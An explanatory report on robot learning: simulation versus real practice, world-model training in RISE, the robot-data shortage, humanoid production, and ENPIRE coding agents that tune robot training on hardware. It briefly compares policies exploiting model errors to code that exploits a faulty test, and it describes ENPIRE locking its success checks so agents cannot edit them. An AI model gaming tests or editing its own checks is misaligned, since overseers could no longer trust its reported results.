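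According to a Stanford (2026) lecture, engineers usually teach robots to walk by training many simulated robots in parallel on varied terrain, pushing them at random and then copying the policy to the real machine. This can produce very robust policies. Understanding AI reports that after the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated practice, a model from the start-up Skild could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn its legs in half. Engineers can also reuse the method. *From Simulation to Reality* describes one version that worked on six robot platforms within weeks.

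Nobody knows in advance how accurate a simulator has to be, so engineers have to find out by trying. *Reticulating Splines*, an arg min essay on control theory, describes an autonomous driving example where a simple, inaccurate model of the car did as well as a more detailed one. A robot that can sense and correct its mistakes quickly may not need precise predictions.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

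Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, says in Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that walking is easier than handling objects because "the floor doesn't do anything." Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence makes a similar point in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*. For walking, engineers mostly need an accurate model of the robot's own body, which they have to build only once, while handling objects requires a model of everything the robot might touch.

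Small errors in simulating contact matter more when a robot handles objects. In 2017, researchers taught a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Rewarding only success didn't work. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, the robot learned in 50 hours, but its awkward grip probably wouldn't have worked on a real hammer, partly because the simulator modelled friction imperfectly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours.

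Soft materials are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid mug's position and orientation, while a shirt can fold in countless ways. Touch sensors are hard to simulate for the same reason, because their readings depend on how a soft fingertip deforms. Cameras add another source of error, because simulated images don't reproduce every reflection and shadow. This matters more for picking up objects than for walking, since a robot can walk using only its joint angles and a balance sensor but usually has to see an object to pick it up.

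Simulation can still be useful for handling objects. Rifaki's *Sim-to-Real Transfer Reading List* includes a 2019 project in which a robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. But engineers can model a single cube in great detail, which they can't do for everything in a kitchen.

### Pick-and-place without real robot data

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, provides the best recent evidence that simulated practice with many objects can transfer to real robots. Scripts produced 1.7 million demonstrations in simulated rooms, varying the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. The scripts also retried failed grasps, so the data included recoveries. A VLA called MolmoBot then learned to copy the demonstrations without any RL or real robot data.

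The researchers tested it on a real arm in four settings, with 120 attempts for each policy. They compared it with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, whose training included more than 10,000 hours of real data. They also trained MolmoBot-Pi0, a policy with the older π0 design, on the simulated data.

| Policy | Robot training data | Average success in simulation | Success on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
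| MolmoBot | Simulated | 64.1% | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | Real | 10.0% | 39.2% |

Much of MolmoBot's 40-point lead over π0.5 on the real arm comes from the choice of model, since MolmoBot-Pi0, trained on the same simulated data, led by only about 7 points, which could be chance. Still, matching π0.5 without any real robot data is impressive. MolmoBot-Pi0 also did much better than the original π0, which has the same design but was trained on real data.

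Simulation can also understate how well a policy works on hardware. π0.5 did much worse in simulation than on the real arm, though the tasks weren't identical. The simulator ranked the three policies correctly but greatly exaggerated how far behind π0.5 was. Engineers who test policies only in simulation could therefore reject one that works well on hardware.

MolmoBot's successes were in picking up and placing objects. In a separate door-opening test, a specialist policy grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, although hardware faults interfered. MolmoBot left out cloth, rope, food, liquids and tasks such as inserting a peg, because current simulators don't model them accurately enough.

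Another approach is to build the simulation from a particular real scene. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes recording a robot, its surroundings and its task, reconstructing them as a simulation, and generating thousands of variations. The company claims that policies trained only in these simulations work on several kinds of robot, including for a two-armed packing task, and that simulated tests predict which policies will do better on hardware. These early results come from a developer of the technology, so they need independent replication.

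### How a robot practises in imagined video

A world model can learn from recordings how a zipper jams or a shirt sags, so nobody has to write the physics by hand. However, it may be wrong about situations that the recordings don't cover.

*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to train robots for three difficult tasks: sorting coloured bricks from a moving conveyor, packing clothes into a backpack and zipping it up, and closing a box around a cup.

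Their world model consists of two networks. The *dynamics model* takes recent images from three cameras and a planned movement of about 1.7 seconds, then generates the images the cameras would record during that movement. Yang and colleagues first trained it on large collections of robot recordings, then adapted it to the three tasks. Each training batch came from only a few tasks but included many different movements, so the network learned how different actions change the same kind of scene.

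The *value model* estimates from an image how well the task is going. It learns from successful demonstrations, where an image halfway through has a target value of 0.5. With these alone, it would produce scores that rise steadily with time, even after a missed grasp, so it also learns from failed attempts, which end with a reward of −1.

The policy first trains on real recordings, much as in RECAP. It then practises in the world model:

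1. The program selects a moment from a real recording, and the policy proposes a movement.
2. The dynamics model generates the camera images that would follow.
3. The value model scores those images, and the program calculates the movement's advantage.
4. The policy trains on the movement, with the advantage as an extra input.

The advantage is a simple difference:

advantage = average value of the imagined images − value of the starting image

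Suppose the starting image has a value of 0.50. If the robot grasps a brick in the imagined images and their average value is 0.56, the advantage is +0.06. If it misses and the average is 0.41, the advantage is −0.09. The policy uses the advantage as in RECAP, except that RISE sorts advantages into ten levels instead of two.

The program can start one more movement from the imagined images. It then returns to a real recording, so an imagined sequence lasts at most about 3.3 seconds. The sequence never has to cover a whole attempt, because the value model can score partial progress.

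One copy of this world model takes up to 2 seconds to generate 1.7 seconds of video, so it is no faster than a robot. It saves time because many copies can run in parallel and nobody has to reset the scene. Each copy's speed still matters. Cosmos, another world model that Yang and colleagues considered, took more than ten minutes to generate the same number of images.

### What RISE achieved and what it still needed

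The table shows success rates on the real robot over 20 attempts each. Every method started from π0.5. DAgger trains the policy on human corrections. DSRL leaves the VLA frozen and learns to choose the random numbers that the VLA turns into movements.

| Training | Brick sorting | Backpack packing | Box closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| DAgger | 15% | 50% | 40% |
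| PPO | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| DSRL | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| RECAP | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

On each task, RISE succeeded in seven to nine more attempts out of 20 than RECAP, which is unlikely to be luck. RECAP may have been at a disadvantage, because Physical Intelligence developed it for a newer model that Yang and colleagues couldn't use. But longer training didn't close the gap, as RECAP still sorted bricks successfully only 30% to 50% of the time after 50,000 more training steps.

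Further brick-sorting tests show where the improvement came from. The policy succeeded 35% of the time without imagined practice, 40% when it tried new movements only from recorded situations, and 70% when it also practised from imagined situations. It seems to have benefited mainly from training on the imagined outcomes of its own movements. The full method scored 70% here but 85% in the main comparison, so results can vary considerably between runs.

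*RISE* (2026) needed a lot of real data before the imagined practice began. Its appendix lists 2,286 to 3,063 human demonstrations and 507 to 610 robot attempts for each task, plus 540 human corrections for box closing. The policy still needed recorded data during practice. In one set of tests, it sorted bricks best when recordings made up 60% of each training batch, with a success rate of 50%. The rate fell to 5% when recordings made up 10% of the batch, and to 30% when they made up 90%.

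Saving robot time also took heavy computation. The dynamics model's initial training took about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and adapting it took another three days on eight. Both parts of the world model then stayed fixed while the policy practised. Yang and colleagues didn't retrain the world model on new recordings from the improved robots, so their results can't show whether repeated cycles would keep producing gains.

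### How mistakes in the model reach the policy

Prediction errors grow when a world model bases each prediction on its previous one. Suppose each 1.7-second prediction misplaces a box flap by 2 millimetres and also makes any earlier error 50% larger. The total error is 2 millimetres after one prediction, 5 after two and 9.5 after three. After ten predictions, or about 17 seconds, it is 23 centimetres, and the rest of the imagined attempt is useless for learning to close the box.

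Training can make matters worse by reinforcing movements that the model overrates, much as it reinforces code that exploits a faulty test.

Suppose a robot makes a good movement in 98% of attempts and a bad one in the other 2%. The good movement works 60% of the time, and the model predicts this correctly. The bad movement works only 5% of the time, but the model predicts 95%. Each training round multiplies each movement's probability by its predicted success rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

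| Training rounds | Share of bad movements | Predicted success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| 5 | 17% | 66% | 51% |
| 10 | 67% | 83% | 23% |
| 15 | 95% | 93% | 8% |

At first, the model's predictions are almost exactly right on average. During training, the policy learns to exploit a rare error in the model until this becomes its main behaviour, while the predicted success rate keeps rising. Hand-written simulators have the same weakness, because a policy can learn to rely on unrealistic friction or collisions. The gap between simulation and reality also affects programs that design training methods. For example, coding agents solved Push-T, a block-pushing task, in simulation but not on hardware.

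RISE stops each imagined sequence after two movements to limit the growth of prediction errors. But such short sequences make the policy depend more on the value model, whose errors the policy can also exploit. Mixing in recorded data helps keep the policy close to movements that have worked on a real robot.

Fresh real data can correct the model. In the example, a few dozen real attempts after round ten would show that success was near 23%, not 83%. Those attempts would also contain many examples of the overrated movement, so retraining on them would correct the prediction where it matters most. This is a good reason to alternate between imagined and real practice, even though real practice requires labels and resets again.

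Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty. Engineers can train several world models and reduce a movement's score when their predictions disagree:

adjusted score = average prediction − *k* × spread of the predictions

Suppose five models predict success rates of 95%, 95%, 40%, 20% and 10% for the bad movement. The average is 52% and the standard deviation is 36 points, so with *k* = 1 the adjusted score is 16%. The sound movement keeps a score near 60% if the models agree about it. The penalty doesn't help if all five make the same mistake, which is possible because they usually learn from the same recordings. RISE has no such penalty, and Yang and colleagues list it as future work.

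### The dispute over simulated and real practice

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder expects robot learning to follow the path of language models. Developers would first train large models to copy people, then improve them with RL. He is highly confident that this RL will happen in traditional simulators built from real scenes. He argues that people can't keep correcting robots by hand for every new task, and that language models became much more reliable once they could practise on many problems with checkable answers.

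The comparison with language models supports the order of training more than the choice of simulators. A coding agent can practise with the same compilers and tests it will use at work, while a robot in simulation practises with a box that only approximates a real one. MolmoBot is better evidence for Vedder's position, as are World Labs' results if others confirm them.

Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg favour practice on real robots. They told Sequoia Capital that they explore simulation as a research tool, but that all the RL for π∗0.6 took place on hardware. Springenberg gave the example of a robot making chocolate boxes. A new shipment of cardboard had poor perforations, so the robot sometimes found two sheets stuck together on its table and could learn to separate them. A simulator that supplied one perfect sheet at a time would never have produced this problem.

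After seeing such a fault once, engineers can add stuck sheets to the simulator and let the policy practise thousands of variations, if they can model how the cardboard sticks and tears. Simulators handle this kind of contact poorly, and real robots still have to discover the faults first.

Physical Intelligence's experience also weakens Vedder's objection to human corrections. Its espresso robot pressed the coffee so hard that it nearly lifted itself off the table, but it learned to be gentler after only 30 to 50 corrected attempts. Springenberg acknowledged, however, that learning this didn't make the robot better at folding boxes. If every fault on every task needs a few dozen corrections of its own, the total could still become unmanageable.

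Hausman also said in late 2025, before MolmoBot and RISE, that simulated RL had been less successful at handling objects than at walking. MolmoBot weakens the broader claim that simulated data can't teach a robot to handle objects, but it learned by copying scripts, not through RL, and its tasks were much simpler than making boxes. RISE did use RL on soft and awkward objects, but in a world model trained on thousands of real recordings. It therefore supports Hausman and Springenberg's view that real data is needed, and it also shows that much of the practice can happen off the robot. It isn't direct evidence for Vedder's plan, which relies on traditional simulators.

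Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed in 2026 were less optimistic about simulation than Skild chief executive Deepak Pathak and MolmoBot co-supervisor Ranjay Krishna. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* found that roboticists at a major conference that November still disagreed about how to build general-purpose robots. A useful experiment would give three teams the same starting policy and equal amounts of money and staff time. One team would practise on real robots, one in a reconstructed simulation and one in a learned world model. All three would then test their policies on real boxes from a supplier that none of them had used.

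## How much physical experience robots can supply

If each attempt takes two minutes, including the reset, a robot makes 30 attempts an hour. A fleet of 96 robots, the number that AGIBOT and its partners used to pack phones, could supply about 700,000 robot-hours a year by working 20 hours a day, or 21 million attempts. With one eight-hour shift a day, it would supply 280,000 robot-hours.

### What it costs to notice an improvement

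Part of this time goes into finding out whether a change helped. Suppose engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two policies, and only a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. If the policies' success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, they need roughly:

trials of each policy = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials of each policy | Robot-hours for each policy |
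|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 7 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 | 77 |
| 99.8% and 99.9% | 23,500 | 780 |

In every row, the better policy fails half as often as the worse one. The test has to run until the worse policy has failed about 40 or 50 times, and a good policy takes a long time to fail that many times. So the more reliable a robot becomes, the more robot time engineers need to show that it has improved again.

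Comparing a policy that succeeds 98% of the time with one that succeeds 99% of the time takes 4,600 two-minute tests. A software team can run that many tests at once on 4,600 rented machines and finish in two minutes. A single robot working 20 hours a day would need nearly eight days, and the 96-robot fleet could make about 12 such comparisons a day if it did nothing else. Engineers can reduce the number of tests by using only difficult starting positions, where both policies fail more often, but the result may not hold for ordinary ones.

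### Robot hours and human hours

Collections of robot recordings are still small. Google ran 13 robots for 17 months to record 130,000 attempts for its RT-1 policy, according to Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026). AgiBot World has more than a million attempts at 217 tasks, according to OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025). The largest open collection of robot demonstrations in September 2026 was ABC-130K, with 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI. The 96-robot fleet would produce that many hours in less than two days.

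Much of this data comes from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Tech Times, citing a report by the Silicon Valley Robotics Center, puts the full cost at $118 an hour in March 2026, down from about $340 in early 2024. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) writes that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes their movements clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings seem useful for training.

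The largest collections therefore record people. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the start-up Generalist in November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of data, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the company had over half a million hours. Generalist calls this a robotics dataset, but according to its post *GEN-1*, people wearing low-cost devices produced the data, and the base model trained on no robot data.

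Other companies film people at work or at home. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a garment factory that pays its workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a head camera while they sew. The retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years with up to 600,000 people. Figure pays people to film their chores through an app. They had uploaded over 16 million videos when Figure published *Introducing Index*, and 37.5 million by October. The largest open collection may be Build AI's Egocentric-1M, with about a million hours, though that number comes from a data vendor's blog post, Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* (2026).

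Human video is cheap to record but expensive to prepare for training. An unnamed industry expert put recording at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700 yuan, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the total cost per hour is roughly $85 to $115, close to that of teleoperation. But 易 reports that data collected without a robot sells for only 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so the expert's figure may apply only to footage made to one customer's specification. The founder of one annotation company also found that only about half of what contractors sent was usable, as Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*.

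### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Ambi Robotics. In a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that a large vision-language model trains on. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest such dataset reported by then covered about one year. At that rate, a robot would need 100,000 years to collect as much data as ChatGPT has.

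The figure depends heavily on the language model used for comparison. The table converts tokens to hours of nonstop reading at 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens a word, as Sawtell-Rickson (2026) does in *The Scale of Robot Training*. The last column gives the cost of the same number of teleoperation hours at $118 each.

| Training text | Reading time | Cost as teleoperation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens (GPT-3) | 1,500 years | $1.5 billion |
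| 4 trillion tokens | 20,000 years | $20 billion |
| 20 trillion tokens | 98,000 years | $100 billion |

Goldberg's figure fits today's largest models, which Potter says train on tens of trillions of tokens. GPT-3 was useful for some writing tasks with about a sixtieth as much training data. If a robot could reach GPT-3's level with the same number of hours, the teleoperation would cost $1.5 billion, which a large company could afford.

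Reading time is also an odd way to measure robot data. An hour of reading covers 18,000 words, perhaps on many subjects, while an hour of folding shirts may contain 30 nearly identical attempts. Measured by variety, the gap is even wider than Goldberg calculates. But a warehouse robot doesn't need the physical equivalent of everything on the internet. Nobody knows how many hours of movement are worth an hour of text, so the estimate shows that robot data is scarce but not how much is enough.

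Three months after the editorial, Generalist headed a section of its GEN-0 post "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its evidence was a regular relationship between the amount of pretraining data and the model's error in predicting the next movement:

prediction error = (*c* ÷ amount of data)^α

Here *c* and α are constants for a given task, so each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. If that percentage is 10%, halving the error takes about 95 times as much data. Generalist also found that more pretraining raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons. This is good evidence that extra data keeps helping, but it doesn't show that data has stopped being the limit. Half a million hours is 57 years, far more than one year but far less than 100,000 years.

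The reply also depends on counting human experience as robot experience. Results so far suggest that human experience can replace much of the robot data, but not all. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist reports average success rates of 19% without pretraining, 64% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1 on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 model on over 400,000 hours of human video and reports that average progress through 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Progress counts partly finished attempts, so the share of tasks completed may be lower.

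Goldberg doubted that ordinary internet video would help soon, because it is difficult to recover precise finger movements from flat images. Researchers are working on this problem. *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*, from CMU's Robotics Institute, describes a system that can use any video focused on a person handling an object.

His own solution is to put robots to work sooner by combining learned models with conventional engineering, and to record what they do. Ambi's package-sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years this way, while sorting over 100 million packages. That is about one package every seven seconds, or 17 times as many attempts an hour as a robot doing a two-minute task would make. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help them recover. Sorting also varies much less than housework,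 so a general-purpose robot would probably learn far less from 22 years of it than from 22 years of mixed tasks.

### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more data of the usual kind won't make humanoids dexterous, because dexterity depends on touch. Video shows how a hand moves but not what it feels. For example, a hand pressing a mug with 3 newtons looks the same as one pressing with 5. If skilled handling depends on that difference, more video won't provide the missing information.

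Wearable devices avoid part of the problem. The person wearing one feels the object directly and adjusts to it, so the recorded movement reflects touch even if the recording contains no force measurements. Generalist gives this as one reason its data is faster and more fluid than teleoperation data. The robot can copy the adjustment, but it still has to recognise from its own sensors when to make it.

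Results from 2026 make the strongest version of Brooks's claim hard to defend. *EgoScale* (2026), from Nvidia, trained a policy for many-jointed robot hands on over 20,000 hours of human video and found that transfer to the robot depended on scale. According to EconoTimes, the training also included matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by more robot training, so video alone didn't produce the skill. Generalist's robots folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help, and packed phones over 100 times and blocks over 1,800 times. If every attempt was equally likely to fail, these runs would put the failure rate below about 3.4% for shirts and 0.17% for blocks, with 95% confidence. These limits would be too low if Generalist chose its best runs. The company also says some of the tasks it tried didn't reach 99% success.

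According to Scientific American, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it "a few-years-away problem" that March. Folding a long run of shirts doesn't settle the disagreement, because it shows neither a profit nor a humanoid doing varied work. Brooks also expects successful humanoids to stop looking like people, and early factory use is consistent with that. 杨 (2026) reports in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* that AGIBOT's G2 robots work on electronics and car-parts production lines, and the G series has wheels instead of legs.

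### Keeping the robots running

The fleet can supply 700,000 hours a year only if the robots keep working. In the 96-robot phone-packing run, faults were frequent but brief. One occurred every 35 robot-hours and took away less than half an hour of robot time on average. Most were in computers or networks, so they are little evidence of how joints wear. The robots lost as much time during the operators' lunch hour as they lost to ordinary faults in 77 hours of operation.

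There is less evidence about wear. A Figure 03 humanoid walked on a treadmill for nine days straight, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026). That is 216 hours from one machine with nothing in its hands, but measuring an average time between failures requires running many machines until they break. TechRadar's account of the October updates from Figure, Tesla and Unitree includes no such average, and no figures for battery life or repair labour. Estimating how much experience a humanoid can supply requires these figures. For example, if a robot ran for two hours on a charge and then charged for one, it could work at most 16 hours a day unless somebody swapped its batteries.

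Hands may wear out first because they have so many moving parts. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). If each actuator lasts 50,000 hours on average and they fail independently, one of the 100 in a robot's two hands would fail about every 500 hours, or every 25 days if the robot runs 20 hours a day.

Quick repairs reduce downtime. One interviewee in The Robot Report praised a hand whose fingers can be swapped in two minutes. Switching to a different hand design, however, also requires new data. Generalist collected between two and 80 hours of data for each of the many hands and tools in one demonstration. Even a replacement of the same design may behave slightly differently, and such differences may be why AGIBOT's stool-assembly policy failed on other robots of the same model.

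### How many robots there are

Counts of humanoids vary widely. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). For China alone, one Chinese industry body reported over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and the head of another claimed over 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Definitions may explain some of the difference, because Unitree objects to counting robots on wheels as humanoids.

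Most of these robots don't do factory work. Counterpoint's breakdown, reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), puts 33.6% in entertainment, 27% in data production and research, 12.8% in manufacturing and 4.9% in logistics. The data production and research share is about 5,900 robots. If each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would supply 12 million hours, or about 1,350 years of data, nearly as long as it would take to read GPT-3's training text. But many of them probably spend little time recording useful attempts.

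Tesla has the largest gap between its plans and its output. According to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026), Tesla accounted for almost 5% of the 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025.

| Company | Output | Stated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Just under 800 in 2025 | Up to 20,000 a week by 2027 |
| Figure | Thousands of Figure 03 robots by October 2026 | A fourth-generation humanoid |
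| Unitree | 5,900 to just over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | A possible fleet of 10,000 test robots |
| AGIBOT | 8,400 to 9,700 in the first half of 2026 | Revenue of over 10 billion yuan in 2027 |
| UBTech | About 1,000 in the first half of 2026 | 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026 |

If Tesla made 20,000 humanoids a week, it would produce about as many each week as Smart Analytics Global counted worldwide in six months. Elon Musk has said that reaching this rate needs more engineering work. At its 2026 production rate, Unitree would need more than half a year to build its 10,000 test robots, with none left to sell in that time.

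Parts are another obstacle. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière find that most components are plentiful but precision *reducers*, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint, are scarce. The world's supply in April 2026 would have been enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, half of what Tesla alone would need to meet its target. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. If robots became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

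### Robots that build robots

These estimates leave out robots making more robots. The research organisation Forethought calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion. In 2025 it estimated that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, if AI does all the thinking and robots do all the physical work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government accounts of what each industry buys from the others to estimate a similar doubling time for physical output.

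Suppose a robot works 7,300 hours a year, and making another one takes 7,300 robot-hours, including its share of the mining, parts and factory construction. Each robot can then make one copy a year. If robots last five years, a fifth wear out each year and the total doubles in about 14 months. If they last only one year, the copies just replace the old robots and the total doesn't grow. Doubling also takes longer if there are tasks robots can't do, because production has to wait until people do them.

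A one-year doubling time wouldn't speed up humanoid production at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that production had already been doubling every six months, though from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. Factory labour isn't the main limit yet either. They calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take only 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, not counting those at suppliers. Robot labour would matter more if it also made reducers, built factories faster and kept expanding production after there were no more people to hire.

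Large-scale production would solve the data shortage. If 1.5 million humanoids each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would generate 3 billion hours of experience annually, more than three times Goldberg's 100,000 years. But companies won't build that many until robots can do useful work, and robots can't run a supply chain until they have learned the necessary skills. Deepak Pathak of Skild described this to Understanding AI as a "chicken-and-egg problem". The experience needed to make the first generally useful robots has to come from other sources, such as smaller fleets, simulation or people wearing cameras.

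## Coding agents that run robot-learning experiments

Robot time is scarce, so the choice of experiments matters. Engineers usually make that choice, but coding agents have begun to run this outer loop on real robots, much as they do for small language models in Karpathy's Autoresearch.

Eureka (2023), an early version of this approach, ran only in simulation. A language model wrote the reward code for a robot, then revised it using statistics from the training run. According to *ENPIRE*, Eureka's simulator could run thousands of rollouts a minute, which made this trial and error fast.

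*ENPIRE*, a June 2026 project from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, runs the experiments on physical robots. First, a coding agent and a person prepare a task so that a robot can practise it unattended. Then agents try to raise the robot's success rate without human help.

### Preparing a task to run unattended

In one task, the robot must pick up small pins and push them into holes 4 millimetres wide. Before any experiments start, the agent writes code for three jobs that people usually do: keeping the robot safe, judging each attempt and resetting the scene.

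The safety code limits where the arms can go and how they can move. If an arm exceeds a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins. The controller also caps the gripper's force, so the gripper stalls on a misaligned pin instead of breaking something.

For the success check, a person records a few minutes of successful and failed insertions and specifies how accurate and fast the check must be. The agent then writes a program to tell the two apart. It can study the program's mistakes, but it can't train on the test examples or change how the accuracy is calculated. For pins, it arrived at a check that combines three signals:

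- whether the tip of the pin lines up with the hole in the camera images
- how low the gripper is, which indicates how deep the pin has gone
- how much force the arm feels

Each signal can reveal a failure that another misses. A pin resting on the rim of a hole may look aligned from above, but the gripper will be too high. A pin lying beside the hole may be low enough but misaligned. For another task, threading a zip tie, the agent used two camera views because one could be misleading, and it got the check to run in under 150 milliseconds.

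A few minutes of examples can't show that a check is accurate enough for a very reliable policy. Even if the check judges 100 labelled examples correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, three times the failure rate of a policy that succeeds 99% of the time.

The reset program picks up a pin and holds it over a hole, ready for the next attempt. For a harder task, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, the program has to find the card, grip it, confirm the grip from motor readings, pull the card out of its slot and carry it to a parking position. Once the person is satisfied, the researchers lock all three programs so the agents can't edit them in the second stage.

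### Searching for a better training recipe

The second stage uses up to eight stations, each with two arms, one computer and its own coding agent. The researchers give each agent a working training system and tell it to reach 50 consecutive successes. The agents read papers, form hypotheses, edit the training code and run the robots. They have unrestricted internet access and don't need permission for individual commands.

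The agents share their work through Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of software. Each agent keeps its own branch of the code. If one finds a setting that helps with pins, the other seven can merge it into their branches and test it on their own robots.

The *ENPIRE* project page plots 86 ideas from one pin-insertion run of about three hours. Only a few made much difference:

| Change | Gain in the team's score |
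|---|---|
| Penalise the policy for straying from the demonstrations during RL | 10.8 points |
| Mix demonstrations into the RL data | 3.8 points |
| Correct for errors in the arm's controller | 1.3 points |
| Halve the number of examples in each training batch | 0.9 points |
| Adjust the strength of the penalty | 0.4 points |

These are standard techniques, and the agents started from a system built to use human demonstrations alongside RL. The agents tuned it as a competent engineer would, but faster and in parallel. This work is valuable, though it isn't evidence that they can invent new learning algorithms.

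The score averages the best result each agent has had so far, so a lucky test can raise it and later, worse results can't lower it. One version of the timeline includes a jump of 12.5 points labelled "Re-evaluate", which is larger than the gain from any idea in the table. Either the earlier measurement was too low or the new one was lucky.

### What 99% success means

*ENPIRE* reports that agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on several tasks, including pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. However, an attempt counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that worked only 44% of the time would be enough:

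1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ = 99%

The tries aren't independent, because the robot can see how the last one went. It may correct its aim or make the same mistake eight times. The researchers argue that recovery is part of the skill, which is reasonable for pins, since a missed hole usually wastes only a few seconds. But the figure isn't comparable with success rates from single tries, and a policy that succeeds on 44% of tries would need more than two per pin on average.

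The target of 50 successes in a row is also weaker than it sounds. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing the test on a single try. If agents test many versions, one version may well pass by luck.

The robots reached 100% on pins sooner than with a leading method in which people help during training. Whether this saves time overall depends on how long the first stage takes, since people have to record the examples and check the agent's work. The researchers treat this stage as a one-time effort. It would be easier to justify for a task that many robots will practise than for a one-off job.

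### From simulation to hardware

The researchers compared three coding agents on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Here the agents wrote control rules directly instead of training a network. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. In simulation, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6 took twice as long.

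*ENPIRE* attributes this to friction and robot dynamics that vary between trials and between machines. With that much variation, an agent can easily mistake luck for improvement. For later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine hand-written rules with learning.

Codex did best in most cases, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*. Performance depended on the harness as well as the model. On a simplified version of Push-T, Codex with GPT-5.5 was the fastest combination of harness and model tested, and Opus 4.7 in the Codex harness was the least efficient.

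Another test on the simplified task varied what the agent could see. Codex reached its first success in about 55 minutes when it could look at images directly, about 72 with no vision, and about 99 when it had to ask a separate model to describe the images. Without vision, the agent could work out much of what had happened from the robot's other logs, while repeatedly questioning the second model slowed the work. Extra information may therefore not speed up research if it is slow to get.

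### Eight robots, two and a half times the speed

Going from one robot and agent to eight cut the time to solve Push-T from about five hours to two, and the time for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. This helps if a laboratory wants an answer the same afternoon, but it uses robots inefficiently. On Push-T, eight robots running for two hours used 16 robot-hours, over three times what the single robot needed.

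A rough calculation shows where this leads. Assume that part of the work takes a fixed time and the rest divides evenly among the robots:

time = fixed part + divisible part ÷ number of robots

The two Push-T results then imply a fixed part of about 1.6 hours. Even a hundred robots would take at least that long, because someone still has to come up with the right idea, code it and test it. The real limit could be higher or lower, since the formula leaves out coordination between agents and two results are too few to test it.

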